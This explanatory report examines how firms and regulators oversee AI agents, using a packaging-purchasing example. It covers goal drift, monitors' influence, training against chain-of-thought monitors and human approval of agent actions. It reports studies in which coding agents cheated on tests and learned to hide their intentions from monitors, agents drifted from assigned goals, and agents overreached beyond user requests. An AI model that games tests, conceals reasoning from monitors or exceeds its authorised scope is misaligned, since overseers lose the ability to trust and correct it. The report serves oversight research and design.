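| A board committee | Can overrule management if the company's rules allow | Depends on what others tell it |
| An outside auditor | Can advise and publish, but can block only if the company has agreed to this | Needs the company's cooperation |
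| A regulator | Can restrict or withdraw a model if the law allows | Often acts only after release |

In practice, management usually decides. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This shows that a company will sometimes give up a launch because of its own findings. It is weaker evidence that management will reliably do so, because outsiders seldom learn of worrying results that did not stop a release.

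OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch until safety concerns had been addressed. Under Transluce's agreement, the committee will receive the evaluators' complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can bring disputes about access directly to it. Transluce cannot veto a launch, but it can inform the people who have the power to delay one. Its findings can lead to a delay only if they arrive before the launch and the committee is willing to oppose management. Transluce's report may take months, and the pilot does not require OpenAI to wait for it.

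Companies still make their own commercial decisions under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. The signatories pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary, and a company could apparently release a model despite a damning audit without breaking it. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping the pledge, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

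California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by them. This could make bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not stop a company from releasing a model that a good auditor had criticised. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits of frontier developers. Even when an audit is compulsory, the company still decides what to do with the report unless the law makes release depend on the result.

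California can also use the courts. It sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to change its conduct, but a lawsuit over past incidents is a slow way to stop an upcoming release.

The European Commission has more direct powers under the EU AI Act, which it has been able to enforce against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, with or without the help of independent experts. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

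Unlike the rules for medicines, the Act does not require companies to get the Commission's permission before each release, so the Commission will usually act on a model that people already use. Withdrawal can still work if customers reach the model through the company's servers, because the company can switch off access. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it.

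## Can an observer change an agent's objectives?

Overruling a purchase order affects only that order, but changing an agent's objective affects every later one. Suppose the purchasing director tells the agent to cut packaging costs. Over three months, the agent moves much of its business to cheaper suppliers that often deliver late. The monitor compares 100 recent orders with 100 from before the instruction.

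| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of an order | £5,900 | £5,300 |
| Missed deliveries | 2 | 10 |

The firm has saved £60,000 but missed eight more deliveries, so the change pays only if a missed delivery costs less than £7,500. The monitor can calculate that threshold, but the director must make the commercial judgement of whether a missed delivery costs £3,000 or £20,000, which depends on how much spare stock the firm holds and which customers it is willing to disappoint.

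The agent has also done what the director asked, so the monitor cannot just report that it has abandoned its objective. The firm needs to distinguish between four actions that are easy to confuse.

| Action | Example | Who should have the power |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a departure | The objective allows only approved suppliers, and the agent has used others | The monitor |
| Restore the approved objective | Send the agent the approved wording again, unchanged | The monitor, if the firm has authorised it |
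| Clarify an ambiguous objective | "Cut costs, but use no supplier that misses more than 3% of deliveries" | The director |
| Replace the objective | "Keep both warehouses stocked, even if costs rise" | The director, or the board if company policy changes |

The 3% limit is a clarification if the director had always assumed that deliveries would stay reliable, but a new objective if the director had been willing to accept delays. Only the director knows which, so a monitor that clarified the objective by itself would be guessing. Even restoring the old wording can be a mistake if the agent had a good reason to depart from it, such as a flood at an approved supplier's factory. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing acceptable adaptation from drift as an open problem.

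### How researchers measure goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective over time. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to monitor their agents continuously, and suggests they look for goal drift. To measure drift, they need a baseline to compare each agent's behaviour with.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had AI agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts, set a goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In the baseline run, the agents worked without interference. In the test run, they received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, but never a direct order to change. If *b* is the share of the available money that an agent put into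 suitable stocks in the baseline run, and *e* is the share in the test run, then

drift = *b* − *e*, or 0 if *e* is larger.

An agent that invests 80% in suitable stocks normally and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. The researchers ran each test with 20 random variations. When the system prompt only stated the goal, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only one, and that they should spend their whole budget on it, significantly reduced drift in every case.

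Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and a score based on how the agent's money was divided at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable − unsuitable) / total.

A portfolio with 80% in suitable stocks and 20% in unsuitable ones again scores 0.2. Every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But several newer models, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued in the same direction when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The packaging firm could therefore replace its agent and still have the problem if the new agent reads the old one's order history and copies its choice of suppliers.

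Menon and colleagues ran each stock-trading test only ten times, and their models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents drifted much more readily in some directions than in others, so a low drift score for one pair of goals may not hold when the goals are reversed.

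### When the baseline is vague or wrong

If the objective is vague, a drift score partly measures the objective's wording. Menon and colleagues found that some agents had drift scores above zero even though their written messages agreed with the goal. The system prompt had not told them to also sell the stocks they already held. When the researchers added this requirement, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently, where before it had done so imperfectly.

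"Cut costs" has the same fault, because it leaves unclear whether late deliveries count as a cost. A monitor that counted only prices would report that the agent had saved £60,000, while one that also counted £8,000 for each missed delivery would report that the agent had raised the firm's costs by £4,000.

The baseline run can also be a poor standard for comparison. Under the 2025 formula, an agent that puts 50% of its money into suitable stocks normally and 45% under pressure scores only 0.05, although under pressure most of its money goes elsewhere. If the packaging firm took its baseline from a month when the cheap suppliers were closed, it would mistake a change in the market for a change in the agent.

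Worse, the objective itself may be wrong. In a second experiment, Menon and colleagues had agents order the queue in a simulated emergency room and told them to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Moving a dying uninsured patient to the front raised an agent's drift score, so an agent could get a perfect score only by leaving that patient to wait. The researchers chose this goal to create a conflict, but the experiment shows that low drift is evidence that an agent obeyed its instructions, not that anyone should have given them.

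A single score can also hide the cause. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "binding drift", in which the agent still has the goal but loses track of what it refers to, from "commitment drift", in which the goal is missing from the text the agent is working with. The purchasing agent might still have the instruction to use approved suppliers but mix up which ones they are, or it might no longer have the instruction at all. Resending the instruction would probably fix only the second problem.

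### A procedure for changing the objective

If the director does want a reliability limit, the firm needs an orderly way to introduce it.

| Part | Who or what | For the reliability limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Anyone, including the monitor | Submits the new wording with the figures on missed deliveries |
| Reviewer | The warehouse manager, who did not write the proposal | Runs a copy of the agent on last quarter's requests, without placing orders, and compares its choices |
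| Approver | The purchasing director | Decides whether 3% is the right limit and signs the exact wording |
| Version history | A record that neither the agent nor the monitor can edit | Stores version 4 of the objective, with the date, the reason, the names and the model in use |
| Way back | Version 3, and a condition for returning to it | Returns the agent to version 3 if costs rise by more than 8% in a month |

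The reviewer could borrow a test from *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which proposes a framework for governing military agents. Operators write sample instructions with the meanings they intend, then compare those meanings with the agent's interpretations. The framework also checks whether a correction has worked by dividing the actual change in behaviour by the intended change. If the new objective should move 50 orders a month away from unreliable suppliers and only 20 move, the ratio is 0.4, even if the agent has acknowledged the instruction. Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission but does not test it.

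Some agents continue to pursue an old objective after it has been changed. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. The packaging firm should therefore start a new session without the old history and check the first few orders. It also has to give the monitor the new version at the same time, or the monitor will report the agent as drifting when it is following the new instruction. Going back to version 3 later would restore the old instruction, but it would not reinstate any contracts the agent had cancelled in the meantime.

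### Influence without authority

A monitor that has no right to change an agent's objective may still change it in practice, for example because its corrections become part of the text that the agent works from. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a "steering agent" that watches another agent during a task. It quickly estimates how much an intervention would matter and, if the estimate is high enough, reasons at greater length and writes a correction.

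A trained steering agent raised a search agent's average score on seven sets of questions from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100, with about one correction per task. The researchers never retrained the search agent, so the gain came from the corrections. In a team of five agents, the steering agent could reject a message or attach a guidance note to it. An untrained version that intervened at every handover lowered the team's score by 7.1 points and increased the steps per task from 9.2 to 24.1. The trained version raised the score by 5.3 points.

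These questions had known answers, so the researchers could reward corrections that helped. There is no known answer to how much reliability is worth. If the purchasing monitor keeps adding "prefer suppliers with better delivery records" to the agent's instructions, it in effect decides this for the director. The firm could prevent this by letting the monitor repeat only approved wording and treating any other guidance as a proposed change to the objective.

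Blocks can have a similar effect. Suppose the monitor holds half of all orders from new suppliers and none from old ones. An agent that remembers which orders went through may stop proposing new suppliers. The firm would then be buying only from old suppliers, although nobody had approved that policy. The cause might not be clear from the final purchases alone, so the director should also compare what the agent proposed before and after the monitor was introduced.

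The monitor's scores have the most lasting influence if a developer uses them as rewards in training. The training then changes the model itself, including how it behaves in tasks the monitor never sees. Blocking the agent's access to the monitor does not prevent this, because the influence runs from the monitor to the agent.

### Why training against a monitor can weaken it

If a model loses reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating, it can improve its score by behaving honestly or by becoming harder to catch. Suppose honest work earns 6 points, cheating earns 10, and getting caught subtracts 8. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, cheating averages 2.8 points, so honest work scores higher. But if the model can hide its intentions so that the monitor catches only 20%, cheating averages 8.4 points, and training will favour a model that cheats and hides it.

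In 2025, OpenAI studied this with coding agents that had to make software pass its tests. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning and actions was very successful at catching attempts to subvert the tests. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little training on this reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With too much, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but wrote reasoning that hid their intentions.

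*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found a similar pattern in three training environments. When models earned a reward for satisfying the monitor, cheating spread more slowly, but they still learned to cheat and to conceal it, and the monitor became less accurate. In two of the environments, some concealment appeared even when the reward covered only the task. Rewarding reasoning that carried more information about the output kept the reasoning useful to the monitor and prevented or substantially reduced cheating. Rewarding models for satisfying the monitor therefore seems to be a poor choice.

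OpenAI's researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on a model's reasoning, even if the model's behaviour improves less as a result. Developers can do this by hiding the reasoning from the automated grader that scores the model's work during training, so that it scores only the answer and the actions. A monitor can still read the reasoning, but its findings never affect the reward. The benefit, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), is that reasoning may contain information, such as an intention to misbehave, that training discourages a model from showing in its answers.

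Keeping a model's reasoning hidden from the reward function is hard in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6. The exposure makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good conduct, though it does not prove that the models learned to hide anything.

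In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability. This is reassuring about ordinary training, but the finding predates Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor, perhaps for reasons unrelated to graders. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Apollo Research's pilot may provide an outside check. thezvi reports that it will cover whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' control and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

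Developers can also weaken a test by adjusting a model until it passes, even if they don't use the test as a reward. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. This was a sound use of observers' findings, because people decided what to change. But a pass means less once a developer has adjusted the model to achieve it, so developers should keep some tests and monitors out of this process.

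### Can people set the goals and still lose authority?

The person who sets an objective may lose control over its results even if no observer interferes with the objective. Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, distinguishes the authority to choose a goal from the authority to decide from moment to moment how to pursue it. If a chief executive sets a strategy and an AI system carries it out through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews, Rohde argues, the executive's authority becomes "nominal in practice". In Rohde's example of a company that uses AI to run its supply chain, staff monitor the system and handle exceptions but do not direct it, because the system has already chosen the suppliers and the timing.

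This can happen even when the agent obeys. Rohde considers over-obedience the greater danger, because a system that minimises cost will sacrifice any quality that nobody has told it to protect. Suppose the purchasing agent places 2,000 orders a month and each month moves another 2% of the firm's business to cheaper, less reliable suppliers. No order breaks a rule, and a director who reads 20 orders a month sees only 1% of them. After a year, 24% of the business has moved, though the director never chose this.

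But human buyers also make choices that nobody reviews, and their director keeps authority by noticing where those choices lead and changing course when necessary. A director can do the same with a fast agent, since software can add up a year's 24,000 orders in seconds. Rohde's argument is strongest where nobody looks at the total, or where the firm can no longer go back, perhaps because its old supplier has closed. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often either happens.

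Rohde's remedy is a "Governance Twin", a separate layer of software that monitors an agent's decisions as they accumulate, detects drift and gives people a way to intervene. It could show the director the change in suppliers within a month or two. But someone has to define what counts as drift, and if the software's designers do, they take over some of the director's authority.

The director can also keep more authority by delegating less. A narrower mandate might let the agent choose only among ten named suppliers and drop any that misses more than 3% of its deliveries. The mandate could also expire after three months, and the agent could then only repeat existing orders until the director renewed it. If the agent was still moving 2% of the business a month, the director would have to consider the change at 6%, well before it reached 24%.

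When an agent's authorisation needs renewing can depend on what the agent has done as well as on the date. Under Sahoo's "irreversibility budget", each action uses up points according to how hard it is to undo, and the agent must pause for new authorisation when the points run out. If a routine order used 0.001 points and dropping a supplier used 1, an agent with 5 points could place 2,000 orders and drop three suppliers.

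Under a narrow mandate, the agent cannot accept a good offer from an eleventh supplier. The director also has little authority over renewal if refusing is no longer practical. The firm should therefore keep placing some orders with its old suppliers, even at higher prices, so the director can still go back to them.

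## Can the people who keep these decisions make them well?

A director who renews an agent's mandate without reading the figures still has authority over the agent but isn't using it. The same can happen with any decision a firm reserves for people, such as approving an order above the limit or letting a paused agent continue. In recent experiments, people who had to approve agents' actions let many harmful ones through, so a firm needs to design the reviewer's job as carefully as the monitor.

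### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that only a person who meets four conditions can do this. The table applies these conditions to the £5,900 order, which the monitor is holding until the purchasing director answers.

| Condition | What it requires | How the director could fail it |
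|---|---|---|
| Power to affect the outcome | A refusal stops the order | The order goes out at 17:00 whatever the director answers |
| Adequate knowledge | The director knows enough about the order and the options | The message contains a risk score but not the morning's order |
| Self-control | The director can choose a response and carry it out | The director has not slept, or is on the 80th alert of the day |
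| Fitting intentions | The director wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due | The director's bonus depends on keeping orders moving |

The director has to meet all four. Someone with a complete file on the order but no way to stop it can only watch it go out. Sterz and colleagues also rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a refusal that everybody ignores. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act keep a system in the high-risk class if the person added to it cannot in fact overturn its output.

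Some reviewers can't get the knowledge they need. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects tumours from patterns doctors cannot see, so a doctor cannot check the tool by looking at the same scan. The purchasing director, by contrast, could find out whether each warehouse needs boxes by phoning it.

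According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A director who could not stop an order, or could not have known what was wrong with it, is therefore not to blame for letting it through. The fourth condition is separate because a responsible person may still want the wrong thing.

The paper draws these conditions from earlier research and does not test them in an experiment. It also does not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the risk. Two minutes and a summary may be enough for an order for boxes, but not for a £200,000 payment to a new bank account.

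### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence. It is especially likely when the system is usually right, because checking seldom seems worth the effort. If the purchasing agent makes one serious mistake in 1,000 orders and each check takes five minutes, the director needs about 83 hours of checking to find one mistake. Skipping any single check is reasonable, but a director who skips them all will miss the mistake.

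People can trust a system even after it has failed. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had already malfunctioned, yet every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route.

Alert fatigue has a different cause from automation bias. People stop reading alerts closely when they receive too many and most are false, as is common when harm is rare. A more accurate monitor would reduce alert fatigue, but automation bias might get worse as the agent becomes more accurate, since the director would have even less reason to check its work.

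Loss of practice takes longer to develop. A director who negotiates with suppliers every week knows roughly what boxes should cost. After two years of approving the agent's orders, the same director may not notice a price 20% too high, and may struggle to take over if the agent fails. Htin argues that people need to practise responding to specific failures. In the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover.

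### How often people approve agents' requests

Claude Code normally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people approve carelessly, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and each approves 970. The first refuses all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones, while the second refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but only the first has prevented any harm.

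The requests users see are also not a fair sample of what agents do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

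### Two experiments on approval

To measure how many dangerous requests people catch, researchers must already know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then tested the same commands on its auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks actions and blocks the risky ones.

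| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

(Anthropic published the 143, the 937 and the two disagreements, 800 and 6. The other figures follow by arithmetic.)

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits alert fatigue, though people who got through 50 requests may have been faster or less careful from the start.

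The testers were not working on their own projects, so mistakes had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own code. Anthropic does not report how many harmless requests the testers refused. It also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since it was using the study to justify making auto mode the default. The classifier did worse in an earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded then that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

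Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

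People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 34 participants each approved or refused an agent's actions one at a time, including seven that overreached. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40.3%), so they caught about 60%. The experiments differed too much for either 14% or 60% to be a general estimate of how well people supervise agents.

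The same study tested whether people do better when they write permission rules beforehand. In its first randomised sample, participants who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each step (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points). Only 16 people wrote rules in that sample, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that firms may let more overreach through if they try to reduce approval fatigue by having each employee write rules for an agent.

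### Blamed for what they could not prevent

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, worries about officials who are formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the time or understanding to influence them. She calls this "setting the human up for failure", according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026). Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame when a system fails. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a process "quasi-automation" if people are there only to rubber-stamp the result.

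Htin's main example is a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving Uber car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and hit her while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver could have prevented the crash by watching the road, but Uber had assigned the driver to monitor the car for long, uneventful periods, when attention tends to lapse.

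Social workers who use predictive software find it harder to avoid blame. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

The purchasing director could end up in the same position. Suppose the monitor escalates 200 orders a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves little time for other work and none for phoning a warehouse. If one of the orders is fraudulent, the audit record will show that the director approved it. To make the record fair, the firm should also store how many cases the director had that day, how long this one was open and what the message contained.

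People can also use the liability-sponge argument to excuse too much. A director who had an hour, the full evidence and the power to refuse, but approved the order without reading it, deserves some of the blame. The four conditions help an investigator distinguish such a director from a liability sponge by checking whether the director had enough power and knowledge to stop the order.

The law places some duties on organisations that do not control the reviewer's workload. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff. Htin proposes treating a deployer as negligent if it puts a person in charge of a system without designing the job around what people can do. This seems fairer, since the packaging firm decides whether its director gets five escalations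 a day or 200.

### Should a person approve everything?

Having the director approve every order would cost the packaging firm more than it saved. Suppose the agent places 2,000 ordinary orders a month, one in 1,000 is improper, and each improper order loses the firm £2,000. The expected loss is £4,000 a month. If the director spends three minutes on each order and an hour of the director's time costs £60, reviewing them all costs £6,000. A reviewer who caught every improper order would save only £4,000, and one who caught 13.6% of them would save £544.

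Approving everything may also make people worse at catching the cases that matter. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant approval can lead to habituation, fatigue and superficial consent. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) adds that many AI systems produce too many outcomes for people to evaluate one by one, and that people may react too slowly to prevent harm.

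But the same arithmetic supports human approval of large or irreversible actions. Suppose the agent also makes 20 large payments a month, one in 200 is fraudulent, and each fraud would cost £100,000. The expected loss is £10,000 a month. Spending half an hour on each payment costs £600 a month, so the review pays for itself if the director catches just 6% of the fraud. A reviewer who has half an hour for each of 20 cases should do better than one who has just clicked through 50 requests.

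Shi and DiFranzo would put checkpoints before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, and where uncertainty is high or the action affects other people. A request for approval that appears after the payment has gone out is useless. Buyers may find it hard to compare products on this point. In 63 public papers and documents about agents, Shi and DiFranzo found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37 but of where the checkpoints were in only six. (Developers may have checkpoints that they do not describe publicly.)

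Another reason for human decisions has little to do with catching errors. Fink thinks people are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but can listen to those its decisions affect. For example, a small supplier that the agent dropped for late deliveries might explain that a flood closed its only road. Someone at the firm has to be able to hear this and put the supplier back on the list. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* criticises common assumptions about people's judgement but still calls human oversight a necessary safeguard.

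### Fewer cases and a better sample

The packaging firm should start by sending the director fewer escalations. In the earlier experiment by Kale and colleagues, escalating selected cases worked better than blanket oversight. Claude Code's auto mode also asks for human approval selectively. After the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route, and manual approvals return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. However, reviewers never see the actions that the classifier wrongly allows.

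The firm can also improve what each escalation contains, and test the change on its own staff. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) provides a useful design. Each of its 80 volunteers made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other linked them to their combined consequences. Any difference between those two groups would point to the arrangement rather than to extra information. The study includes legitimate requests as well as unsafe ones. Without the legitimate requests, a screen that frightened people into refusing everything would appear to work well.

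Routine orders that no longer go to the director still need some review. If the director checks a random 100 of the 2,000 orders a month, the chance of seeing a particular improper order is 5%. But if the agent has made the same mistake in 20 orders, the chance of seeing at least one of them is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Random checks, like sampled logs, are therefore better at finding repeated faults than a single fraud. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system. The paper proposes a framework and does not measure how much harm each kind of oversight prevents.

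### Testing the reviewer

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that ordinary compliance testing, which often relies on checklists, cannot easily establish that human oversight is effective. The firm can use a checklist to confirm that the director has a refuse button and has attended a course, but it can plant bad orders to find out whether the director notices them. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, similarly suggests measuring how often reviewers detect and override wrong outputs.

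A few planted cases give only a rough estimate. If the director catches 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The firm also has to make sure that approving a test order cannot send it to a supplier. It should also count the genuine orders the director refuses, because a director who refused everything would get a perfect score on the planted cases.

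Anthropic's experiment shows that planted cases can measure performance, but it did not test whether they improve it. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with system errors helped people recognise such errors later, so the firm could also use test orders for training. The director could also place a few real orders each month without the agent to slow the loss of practice.

### Time, a second opinion and freedom to refuse

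A reviewer's time limits how many cases the firm can sensibly escalate. If a careful answer takes 12 minutes and the director has an hour a day, the firm can send five cases a day. If it sends 20, each gets three minutes. The firm then has to escalate fewer cases, find another reviewer or accept that the director will not read them properly.

The director may make better use of that time by forming an opinion before reading the monitor's recommendation. Once people have seen a system's answer, they tend to notice the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to partly reduce this effect, but that they like the system less. The delay may not be worth it for an urgent hold.

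A second reviewer, like a second monitor, helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of this for one person paired with one classifier. The testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those the classifier had allowed. Adding the testers would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Two purchasing experts might complement each other better, provided the second answers before seeing the first one's decision.

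None of this helps if the director is afraid to refuse. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that having to justify decisions can make reviewers more careful, but can also discourage them from overriding a system if only overrides require a report. They don't estimate the size of the effect. The packaging firm could ask for one line of explanation whether the director approves or refuses. It should also leave the cost of reasonable refusals out of the director's performance targets, and check how often senior managers reverse the director's refusals, because refusing becomes a pseudo-option if they reverse nearly all of them.
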